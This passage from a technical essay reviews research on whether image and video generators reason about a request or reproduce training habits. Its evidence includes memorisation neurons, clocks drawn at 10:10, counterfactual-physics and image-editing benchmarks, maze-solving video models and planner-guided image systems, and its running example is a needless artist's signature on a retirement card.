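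After training on 3 million videos, the largest model in the main comparison had an error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos and 0.427 on those outside it. The measuring method itself had an error of 0.010, so the within-range result is almost perfect. More data didn't reliably reduce the out-of-range error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a still larger model brought no improvement.

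How the models failed is more informative than how large their errors were. In one test, the researchers trained a model on videos of fast balls and mirror images of those videos, so that balls moved both ways. When given a slow ball, the model could make it turn round after the opening frames, apparently imitating a fast ball from the training set. In another test, all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue. When given a red square, the model could turn it into a ball. Across such tests, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and then shape.

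A retirement card in the style of a magazine cartoon is comparable to the red square. The style is a strong cue for a signature, as red was for a ball, but the card's purpose is a cue against one. A model that relies on the most similar examples may follow the style. Simulations of coloured shapes can't show whether real image models rank style above purpose.

The same study also found that models can improve at handling new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulation, four objects out of eight possible kinds fell and collided with each other and a red ball. The researchers held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When they increased the training set from six combinations to 60, the share of physically implausible videos for the unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. The number of videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so we can't tell how much of the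 gain came from variety and how much from quantity. A cartoon on a retirement card is arguably a new combination of familiar things rather than a value outside the known range. A model might therefore get the card right after seeing enough other combinations of style and purpose, without learning any general rule about when a signature is useful.

Kang and colleagues conclude only that scale alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. Later surveys are similarly cautious. *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) grants that the leading models show physical coherence, but asks whether an apple falls in a generated video because the model represents the physics or because the prompt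 said that it falls. The ball experiments avoid that ambiguity because they have no text prompt. They show that a model can fit its data almost perfectly without learning the underlying rule. But their models had at most 456 million parameters and learned only from simple shapes, so the experiments don't show that every larger model does the same.

### Finding the components behind a copy

Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers modify the trained network without changing the training data. Most of them work on cross-attention, which links the patches of the picture to the words of the prompt. For each word, a cross-attention layer computes a *key*, which helps set the weight each patch gives the word, and a *value*, which is the content the patch receives. Each value is a list of numbers, and *Finding NeMo* treats each position in that list as a neuron.

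The search starts with a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. For such a prompt, the first denoising step looks much the same whatever the starting noise, and this similarity serves as a quick measure of copying. The researchers then look for neurons that respond unusually strongly, using

z = (activation on this prompt − average activation) / standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation come from prompts that cause no copying. A neuron that normally averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and reaches 0.50 on the suspect prompt, has z = 6. They first switch off every neuron with z above 5 or below −5 and lower this threshold until the copying stops. Many of the neurons caught this way are innocent, so they switch them back on, layer by layer and then one at a time, and keep off only those without which the copying returns.

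A median of four neurons remained for prompts that made the model copy a whole image, and 21 for prompts that made it copy a template. A single neuron was enough for 28 of the whole-image prompts, but about a third of the template prompts involved 50 or more. For whole-image copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the median SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80.

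Some neurons were involved in copying for several prompts. One was involved in copying several podcast covers and another in copying pictures of people. Together, these two accounted for 17% of the prompts that copied whole images. Two more were linked to iPhone cases. If a network had a component for signed cartoons, it might look roughly like the podcast cover neuron. But the researchers selected that neuron for its role in reproducing particular covers, so the same search might not find a component that adds new signatures to new drawings.

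The researchers describe the neurons as a trigger for copying that other parts of the network carry out. The neurons don't contain the pictures themselves. The researchers searched only some of the value layers, after preliminary tests in which switching off neurons in the convolutional layers didn't stop the copying.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* studies larger units called attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. The researchers compare each head's attention pattern for a prompt with its pattern for an empty prompt. In the first four cross-attention layers, memorised prompts produce a very large difference in a few heads. Suppressing the three heads with the largest difference in each layer reduced copying the most. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, and suppressing the three with the smallest difference had almost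 none.

### What the interventions do to the rest of the picture

Suppression is useful as evidence only if it leaves most of the picture intact. *Finding NeMo* switched off up to 750 neurons and found no significant loss of image quality on ordinary prompts.

Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, intervene while the picture is being made. At each denoising step, they look for words or markers in the prompt that attract far more attention than the rest, usually more than three standard deviations above the average, and weaken the attention to them. They then steer the picture towards the estimate with the weakened attention and away from the usual one:

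new estimate = u + s × (weakened − u) − r × (usual − u)

Here u is the estimate without a prompt, and s and r set the strength of the pull and the push.

The table shows how these methods changed copying and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. All the figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rows use different sets of prompts, so the change within a row is more informative than the difference between rows.

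| Intervention | Kind of copy | SSCD | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off selected neurons | Whole image | 0.83 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Suppress three heads in each of the first 4 layers | Mixed | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| Suppress three heads in each of all 16 layers | Mixed | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| Weaken attention and steer away | Whole image | 0.88 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Weaken attention and steer away | Template | 0.78 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.19 |

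(For the heads, these are results of a gentler method, which removes only the part of a head's activity that the prompt adds.)

A lower CLIP score doesn't always mean a worse picture. Zhao and colleagues report that ordinary training captions score about 0.30 on this model, while captions whose images it copies score 0.35. Some of the fall to 0.27 may therefore reflect only the loss of an unusually good match between image and caption. The fall to 0.17 in the third row is harder to explain this way. An intervention that strong disrupts the prompt's influence in general, so if a signature also disappeared, we would learn little about the signature.

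Templates are harder to suppress than whole-image copies, at least in this version of Stable Diffusion, though in version 2.0 the same method reduced the SSCD score for templates from 0.74 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues also found that the marker at the end of the prompt attracts a lot of attention during whole-image copying but less than usual in the early steps of template copying, so no single place in the prompt reveals both kinds. A signature that recurs on many different drawings has more in common with a template than with a whole-image copy, so the success of these methods on whole images is a poor guide to how well they would work on signatures.

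### Marks that do not depend on the prompt

Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, change the prompt instead of a component. They first detect copying before the model has drawn anything. They give it pure noise and ask for estimates as if it were at the start of the process, then again as if it were almost finished. Each time they compare the estimate with the prompt to the estimate without it. Their score is

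score = γ₁ × cos(d_end, u_end) + γ₂ × ‖d_start‖

where d is the difference that the prompt makes, u is the estimate without the prompt, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. For a memorised image, the prompt makes a large difference at the start. Near the end, it mostly pushes in the direction in which the model was already going. (*Anisotropy* in the title refers to the fact that at low noise some directions matter much more than others.)

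With one sample of noise per prompt, the score had an AUC of 0.994 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.953 on version 2.0. The researchers then adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model to lower the score. This reduced copying, but settings that reduced it more also tended to produce pictures that matched the prompt less well and looked less attractive. Because the experiment doesn't change the network, it shows which inputs trigger copying but not where the network stores what it copies.

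The score and the method for choosing attention heads both depend on the difference between having a prompt and not having one, so they may miss stray marks. If a mark is as common without the prompt as with it, the two estimates agree about the mark and their difference contains no trace of it. The model with the toy presumably draws it either way, so both methods would miss the toy, however thoroughly the model had learned it.

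Signatures on magazine cartoons are a better target because they are more common there than in images generally. But a signature is small, and its contribution could easily be lost among the changes the prompt makes to the rest of the picture. It may also depend on the prompt only indirectly. The word "cartoon" could lead to ink lines, and other layers could then add a signature because the half-finished picture looks like a cartoon. In that case, cross-attention may contain no signature neuron to switch off. Suppressing the response to "cartoon" might remove the signature, but only because the picture would no longer be a cartoon.

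### Removed or only hidden

*Finding NeMo* seemed to show that a network stores a copied image in a few places. Some of the same researchers later challenged that idea in *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether removing the neurons identified by the earlier method erased the images from the weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could initially reproduce 98% of their set of memorised images from the original prompts. After the researchers removed the neurons, the figure fell to 20%. It rose to 99% when they gave the reduced model other inputs whose embeddings were close to those of the original prompts.

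A second method, which removes individual weights in a different part of the network, cut the share to 0%, but the new inputs raised it to 72%. A flexible enough input might make a network draw almost anything, so the researchers ran the same procedure on images that the model had not memorised, and the model reproduced none of them. Removing the neurons had broken the link between the prompt and the image but left the image in the weights.

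Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different inputs could produce the same image through different patterns of activity, and that the two removal methods identified inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. They conclude that the memory is spread through the network. Further training of the whole network removed the images more reliably than cutting out a few parts.

If a company switches off a few neurons and the "BLOPER" signatures stop, it may have blocked only one of the ways the model produces them. A differently worded prompt could still bring the name back. Until someone found such a prompt, the model would look to outsiders much like one that had begun to recognise when signatures are useless.

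### Looking for a signature feature

To switch off signatures in general, a researcher would need to find what all signed pictures have in common inside the network. A promising tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. One of these features might be active whenever a signature forms, whoever the artist is. Zhao and colleagues cite SAeUron, a method of this kind, among those that make models forget broad categories or artistic styles instead of individual images. Signatures would be one such category.

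Finding such a feature would be strong evidence of a stored association, particularly if turning it up added signatures to passport photographs and turning it down removed them from cartoons without changing the rest of the drawing. The finding would also count against the view that each signature comes from its own stored picture. It wouldn't settle whether the system can work out when a signature is needed, because a system that reasons about purpose also needs some way to draw signatures.

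Suppose a researcher turns the feature off and the retirement card comes out unsigned. The obvious next test is to request the picture of the forger finishing a canvas. If the forged signature is also missing, the researcher has removed the system's ability to draw signatures and learned nothing about how it decides to use that ability. If the forged signature still appears, the feature was probably closer to a habit of signing cartoons, which leaves open what the planner had inferred about the card.

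## Prompts that contradict what the training images usually show

Researchers can test whether a model follows an instruction or its habits by using a *counterfactual prompt*, a request for a picture that contradicts what training images usually show. The test requires no access to the network's internals. Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, so a generator asked for a watch showing that time will draw the same picture whether it follows the instruction or ignores it. If the request is for 2:35, the position of the hands shows which it did.

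Habit can win even in a model that has learned its data perfectly. Take another invented training set, in which 70% of clock photographs show 10:10 and 0.1% show 2:35. Few people mention the time in a caption, so "2:35" appears in the captions of only one in 200 of the photographs that show it. It also appears, perhaps as part of a product code, in the captions of one in 100,000 photographs that show 10:10. By Bayes' rule, the odds of 10:10 against 2:35, given a caption that contains "2:35", are

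(0.70 × 0.00001) / (0.001 × 0.005) = 1.4

Counting only these two times, the perfect learner draws 10:10 in 58% of the pictures for which users wanted 2:35.

The clock may also be wrong because the model doesn't connect the digits with the position of the hands, because it is bad at drawing hands, or because the grader misread the dial. A correct clock is ambiguous too, since developers may have added training pictures to fix a well-known failure.

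### Clocks, wine glasses and elephants

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four older open models for clocks showing particular times. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6° of the right position. Two hands placed independently at random would both come that close about once in 900 tries, so the models may have been little better than chance.

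The researchers then trained a small network that turns the requested clock-hand angles into extra tokens for the prompt, and lightly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to use them. The fine-tuned model got both hands right in 63% to 78% of pictures, depending on the method of reading the clocks. An older image model can evidently learn to draw 2:35, and had mainly lacked a usable link between the words and the angles.

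Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested current models in October 2026. Every picture had to contain three clocks, and except in a control condition they had to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models read the dials without knowing which times the prompt had specified. These are the results for the 20 newest generators (18 in the last row):

| What the prompt contained | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
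|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were right, and all three were right in 34% of pictures. If each clock's result were independent of the others, all three would be right in only 8% of pictures, so the successes must be concentrated in certain models or scenes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, whatever time was requested.

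With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine of its pictures right, so it could draw the hands but had not determined their positions from the words alone. When the prompt gave no time, Ideogram 4.5 set only 2 of 54 clocks to 10:10, yet none of its nine pictures with digits was fully correct. The two figures come from different platforms that offer the model. A model with little tendency to draw 10:10 can still fail a counterfactual prompt, so failure alone doesn't prove that such a tendency is the cause.

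Similarly, when users asked for a wine glass filled to the brim, image generators used to draw it partly empty, as it usually appears in photographs. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) collects failures of closed models on related prompts, including a cup "filled to the brim with hot coffee" and a completely full egg carton. Failure counts for late-2026 models are hard to find. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reasoning, because the wine glass test is so well known that developers have probably trained their models on it.

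A different explanation applies to older systems that drew elephants when users had asked for none. Captions usually list what is in a picture and rarely mention what is absent, so the word "elephant" mostly appears with pictures of elephants. *RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes image models as generally weak at following negative instructions. Its system puts a planner in front of an existing image model to rewrite "do not keep the stickers" as "a solid and clean surface". A planner could likewise turn "no signature" into "blank paper in the lower corner".

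Many open diffusion tools have a separate box for things to leave out. The software puts those words where the guidance formula normally has the empty prompt, so each step moves the picture away from them. A user who types "signature" into that box may get an unsigned cartoon without the model having to interpret a negation such as "no signature".

### Pictures under altered laws of nature

Clocks test one habit at a time, but Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested many at once in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* by changing the laws of nature. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer comes, until he kills it for Thanksgiving. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, based on laws taught in middle school. Google's language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote 3,000 candidates, and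 five of the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because the outcome was visually unclear or the deduction was flawed.

Each scenario comes at three levels. In one scenario, L1 is an ordinary picture of a person wading in a swimming pool. In L2, the surface tension of water is infinitely strong, and the prompt includes the result, that the person walks on top of the water. L3 includes only the altered law, so the system has to work out that the person won't sink.

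A vision-language model graded each picture from 0 to 1 by answering a list of weighted questions. Whether the picture showed the required outcome counted most, followed by whether the rest of the scene fitted the law. If a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its L2 and L3 scores for that scenario became zero. Lei and colleagues also calculated two summary measures from the average scores:

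prior resistance = L2 / √L1

reasoning retention = L3 / √L2

Despite its name, the second measure is not the share of performance a model retains. A model that scores 0.49 at both L2 and L3 has lost nothing, but its retention is 0.49 / √0.49 = 0.70. The square root prevents a model that scores poorly throughout from rating well just because its score didn't drop.

These are the scores that Gemini-3-Pro gave:

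| Model | L1 | L2 | Prior resistance | L3 | Reasoning retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
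| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Z-image | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Show-o2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

(BAGEL-CoT is BAGEL with written reasoning before the picture.)

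Lei and colleagues suggest that a strong grasp of how the world normally looks can make it harder for a model to depart from the norm, an effect they call "prior lock-in". Their main example is Qwen-Image. Qwen3-VL, used as a second grader, scored it slightly above FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.837 against 0.815 over five runs) but below it at L2 (0.338 against 0.425). When Gemini-3-Pro graded the pictures, FLUX.2-dev scored higher at both levels, so the reversal disappeared.

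The rest of the table doesn't support the idea either. The models rank in nearly the same order on L1 and L2. Between these levels, Nano Banana Pro lost 0.17 and Janus-Pro-7B lost 0.48. Across these 14 models the stronger ones mostly lost less, though in a particular pair the stronger model may lose more.

Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest at every level with both graders. Gemini-3-Pro, which is from the same family, wrote the scenarios and the grading questions. This may have helped Nano Banana Pro, but it probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

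The ratio of L3 to L2 roughly estimates how often a system deduced the outcome. Suppose a system deduces the outcome in a share d of scenarios, draws those outcomes as well as when the prompt states them, and scores zero on the rest. Then L3 = d × L2, and d is about 88% for Nano Banana Pro, 76% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 60% for FLUX.2-dev. These are probably overestimates, because a picture can earn partial credit without deduction.

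Even so, a score of 0.67 at L3 is hard to explain if image systems can only reproduce combinations that are common in their training images. But the score is for the whole system, so a planner could have worked out in words that the person stands on the water, then given the renderer effectively an L2 prompt.

### Other explanations for the lower scores

Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to how models learn: they learn objects so closely together with their usual appearance and behaviour that they can't separate the objects from those traits. Poor instruction-following, rendering limits and grading errors could also produce a similar drop.

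An L2 prompt states the outcome, so the model has nothing to deduce. Every model except GPT-Image-1.5 declined more from L1 to L2 than from L2 to L3. For those models, most of the decline is therefore a failure to draw what the prompt described, and only the smaller drop from L2 to L3 bears on reasoning.

To test whether habit causes that failure, the researchers wrote 198 prompts with simple symbols, some under true rules and some under altered ones, such as gravity that points left. If habit were the main obstacle, the models should have scored much higher on the true rules. The ten open models averaged 0.38 on true rules and 0.33 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. These models are bad at turning either kind of rule into a picture.

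Rendering limits explain less, because the same models can draw unusual combinations. They scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on prompts that combined two things often seen together, and between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare pairs. However, a rare pair of objects is probably easier to draw than a whole scene under a changed law.

The researchers also replaced the names of the key objects or properties in L2 prompts with descriptions. Every open model's score improved, by 0.01 to 0.09. We would expect this if a familiar noun leads a model to produce the appearance usually associated with it, but a longer description may also simply be a clearer instruction.

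Grading probably exaggerates the drop. Lei and colleagues told the grader, Qwen3-VL, to be balanced about ordinary scenes but to search for flaws and judge doubtful cases harshly at L2 and L3. Gemini-3-Pro, grading without that instruction, gave three of the four closed models clearly higher L2 scores. The rule that turns some L2 and L3 scores into zeros lowers results further, especially for weak models.

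To check Gemini-3-Pro's scores, two people graded 1,000 pictures by Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev, and the scores were mostly within 0.125 of theirs. Errors of that size are too small to account for the open models' losses of 0.35 or more. The tendency to draw what training images usually show seems to play a modest part in those losses, and a general weakness at following stated rules seems to matter more.

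### Edits that require inference

The clearest tests of inference don't state the outcome in the prompt. Bian and colleagues used one such test, RISEBench, which first appeared in *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025). It has 360 tasks, each with a picture and an instruction for changing it. A model might have to show how something looks after time has passed (temporal), what an event does to it (causal), how parts fit together (spatial) or the solution to a puzzle such as a maze (logical).

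A picture passes only if it gets full marks for showing the right result, leaving everything else unchanged, and looking plausible. In the original paper, the best model, GPT-4o's image generator, passed 28.9% of the tasks. By June 2026, Bian and colleagues had reported pass rates of about 50% for three newer models.

In October, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, published a successor, RISEBench++, with 1,000 tasks. It adds counterfactual edits and tasks with several steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed:

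| Model | RISEBench, all | RISEBench, logical | RISEBench++, all | RISEBench++, logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 10.6 | – | – |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 51.4 | 21.2 | 40.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 49.4 | 34.1 | 47.8 | 15.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.3 | 37.6 | 54.6 | 36.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | – | – | 56.6 | 27.0 |

The two versions use different tasks and different graders, so a change in score between them doesn't show that a model improved or got worse. Even within one version, the overall score is a poor measure of inference, because a model that infers the right change but accidentally alters the background fails the task. On the older version, GPT-Image-1.5 beat Nano Banana Pro overall, although Nano Banana Pro was better at showing the right result (77.0 out of 100 against 69.7). GPT-Image-1.5 was better at leaving the rest of the picture alone (92.5 against 85.5).

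GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst passed 72% of the counterfactual edits but only 27% of the logical ones, so contradicting what pictures usually show is evidently not the hardest task for it. Some of the logical tasks require the model to discover a rule from examples in the picture, and it passed 18.2% of these. Qwen-Image-3.0 did best among closed models on them, passing 31.2%.

Yang and colleagues also added a language model as a planner to FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a small open image model. The overall score rose from 12.9% to 40.5% without any change to the renderer, so many of the image model's failures must have come from not knowing what to draw. The planner's descriptions helped much less on logical tasks, where the score rose only from 0.5% to 14%.

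### Mazes and visual puzzles

The route through a new maze is hard to guess from what pictures usually show, because a wrong turn ends at a wall. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3, a Google video model, a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides to a green one. They had not trained it for this task. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5×5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

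Ten attempts per maze is a generous allowance. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 14% success rate per attempt would be enough to solve about 78% of them, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. If some mazes were harder than others, the average rate per attempt would have to be higher. Mazes solved by chance also count, but Veo 2 seldom succeeded with the same number of attempts.

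The image model Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. This suggests that its method depends on familiar grids.

Wiedemer and colleagues also tested analogies, in which the model sees one object before and after a change and has to apply the same change to another. Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that lacked the ability should have scored about the same as guessing, so Veo 3 probably had a consistent tendency to do something else.

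A language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably supplied the answer to some puzzles, such as a Sudoku. They therefore checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry puzzles from the picture alone. This makes it more likely that Veo solved those puzzles itself, although Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be the model that rewrites the prompts.

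Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied with *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, a study of Veo 3. They found that the model was promising over short stretches of video but weak at long causal chains, strict geometry and abstract logic, and they called such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. This mostly agrees with Wiedemer and colleagues, who claimed only early forms of reasoning. The two groups differ mainly in how much they infer from partial success.

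Later researchers looked at how a video reaches the goal. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) reports separate scores for fidelity to the maze and for obeying its rules. Veo 3.1 Pro's fidelity was about the same on plain mazes as on mazes with traps (80.5 and 82.2), but its score for obeying the rules fell from 2.5 to 1.5. A video can evidently look right and still break the rules, so the graders in *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) also judge the intermediate frames.

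Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a video to the written steps of a language model. This comparison may be misleading, because a video diffusion model typically removes noise from all its frames together, so it need not generate the last frame after the first. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tracks how the route develops over successive denoising steps in more than 480 mazes. As the title suggests, the models determine the route early in denoising. If so, the denoising steps are a closer match than the frames to a language model's written steps.

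In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 solved 96% of mazes shown as pictures, largely by listing possible moves in text. Without that written search, performance was very low. Trying every path in turn is a kind of reasoning, but it isn't visual planning. If an image system that uses a language model as its planner draws the correct route through a maze, the planner may have found that route before the renderer drew anything.

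### Obeying "no signature" and leaving the signature out

A request for an unsigned retirement card is like an L2 prompt, because it states the result. A generator can follow that instruction without understanding what a signature is for or why someone might leave a card unsigned, just as it can draw a clock showing 2:35 without understanding why someone wants that time.

A request for a cartoon for a colleague's retirement card that doesn't mention signatures is closer to L3. To leave the signature out for the right reason, the system has to work out from the card's purpose that an artist's name doesn't belong there. This would be inference even if the planner did all of it and passed "blank corner" to the renderer.

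The two requests are most informative together. If a system obeys "no signature" but signs the card when the prompt doesn't mention signatures, it can produce an unsigned cartoon but did not infer that it should. If it signs both, the signature on the card is weak evidence about inference, because the system may have correctly inferred that the card should be unsigned and still drawn a signature. A system that signs only when the prompt contains "no signature" has probably reacted to the word "signature", as the older systems did to "elephant".

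If both cards come out unsigned, the system may have inferred the purpose, or it may rarely sign cartoons anyway. Ideogram 4.5 rarely set its clocks to 10:10 but still couldn't draw the requested times, so a system can lack a habit without understanding the prompt. An unsigned card is evidence of inference only if the same system usually signs cartoons in that style when the prompt states no purpose.

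## Models that think before they draw

Language models had proved major open theorems by late 2026, so there is little reason to doubt that a good planner can work out that a retirement card needs no artist's signature. It is much less certain that this conclusion will affect the drawing.

### What OpenAI and Google have built

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published on 21 April, describes thinking mode only briefly. The mode uses reasoning and web search to turn a basic prompt into a more considered picture, and it can make several images from one prompt. The card doesn't explain how the reasoning controls the part of the system that generates the image.

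The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* attributes the change to OpenAI's "O-series reasoning architecture" and describes a model that plans the composition before it generates a pixel. The system card mentions neither, and the article reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the model is diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, so its account of the architecture is best treated as the journalist's interpretation.

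According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), the model can also "double-check its output", and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* lists verifying outputs among its abilities. The only check of the finished picture described in the system card is a search for policy violations. Thinking mode may also compare the picture with the request, but the card doesn't describe such a comparison or specify whether it would cover stray signatures.

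The card compares the two modes on 3,112 prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. In instant mode, 22.0% of the resulting images broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode, which got the same prompts more than once. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. This is good evidence that a planner can keep something out of a picture, even something the user asked for. But OpenAI trained the model to do this, and nobody has reported similar training for needless signatures.

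Another of OpenAI's selling points may make unsigned cards less likely. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes the company promoting the model as better at capturing "the defining characteristics" of photographs, manga and other styles. A signature is arguably a defining characteristic of a magazine cartoon, so a renderer that gets better at the style might well add signatures to more cartoons unless the planner prevents it.

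Only paying users get thinking mode, so we can't tell from a signed cartoon made on a free account whether thinking would have prevented the signature. The two modes hardly differed in content on one odd prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that both handled it well, although the thinking version looked more like a photograph.

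OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) promises more precise edits, up to 50% less waiting and pictures that don't degrade over a series of edits. Neither this post nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions thinking mode, so it is unclear whether the planning changed. The card does describe an unusual test of whether the new models could help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had them draw a picture that contained both a "reasoning scratchpad" and a final answer, so the reasoning was itself made of pixels. Because OpenAI graded only the answer, the test doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped.

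Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons as it makes a picture. Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Banana100* that it produces a reasoning trace along with the image, but that Google's programming interface returns only a summary. In their example, the summary starts with the picture's contents and ends with an evaluation of the result. Occasionally the summary reports a mismatch with the request, and the model draws again. A successor, Nano Banana 2, can also run without reasoning.

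### Turning the thinking on and off

The companies' products are hard to examine from the inside, so most controlled tests use open models. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts that require a small deduction. In one, the model had to draw 3 − 2 erasers. Others set up arbitrary rules, such as that "A" stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and the model had to draw the animal that "A" stands for. Each set of rules came with two prompts that had different answers, and a model had to get both right to score, so it got no credit for always drawing a cat.

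BAGEL, which handles text and images in one network, averaged 0.03 out of 1 when it drew directly and 0.51 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its score rose from 0 to 0.75 on the simplest rule puzzles and from 0.04 to 0.23 on the hardest arithmetic. BAGEL could evidently already do some of the arithmetic, but it used the result in the picture only after writing it out.

Niu and colleagues then had BAGEL make pictures with written reasoning and fine-tuned it on the ones it judged correct, leaving out the reasoning. Its score on one-step arithmetic without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29, so a renderer may be able to act on an inference that isn't in any plan. The same training failed on the harder rule puzzles, where BAGEL learned to draw the same one of the two possible objects every time. It did better when the researchers trained it on the easy puzzles first.

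Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, used visual puzzles in which the system has to work out a rule from example pictures and draw the answer. They ran 200 of these puzzles in several ways: the system drew directly from the puzzle, from its own written answer, or from a written description of the correct answer. The scores are out of 100.

| System | Directly from the puzzle | From its own written answer | From the correct answer |
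|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 planning for Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5 planning for Emu3.5-Image | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |

The two middle rows share a planner and its written answers, but one renderer gained 13.4 points from those answers and the other lost 0.9. A correct plan is therefore of little use to a renderer that can't follow it. Differences of two or three points probably mean little, since the Gemini model scored higher with its own answers than with the correct ones.

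Liu and colleagues also counted the puzzles that a system solved in words and could draw when given the correct answer, but got wrong when it had to produce the picture directly. These made up 4.5% to 9.9% of the puzzles, depending on the system. A signed retirement card would belong in this group if the planner, asked in words, answered that the card needed no signature and the renderer could draw an unsigned one.

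*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the gap between answering in words and answering in pictures widens as weaker models improve, then narrows once they are fairly capable.

### What the written reasoning contributes

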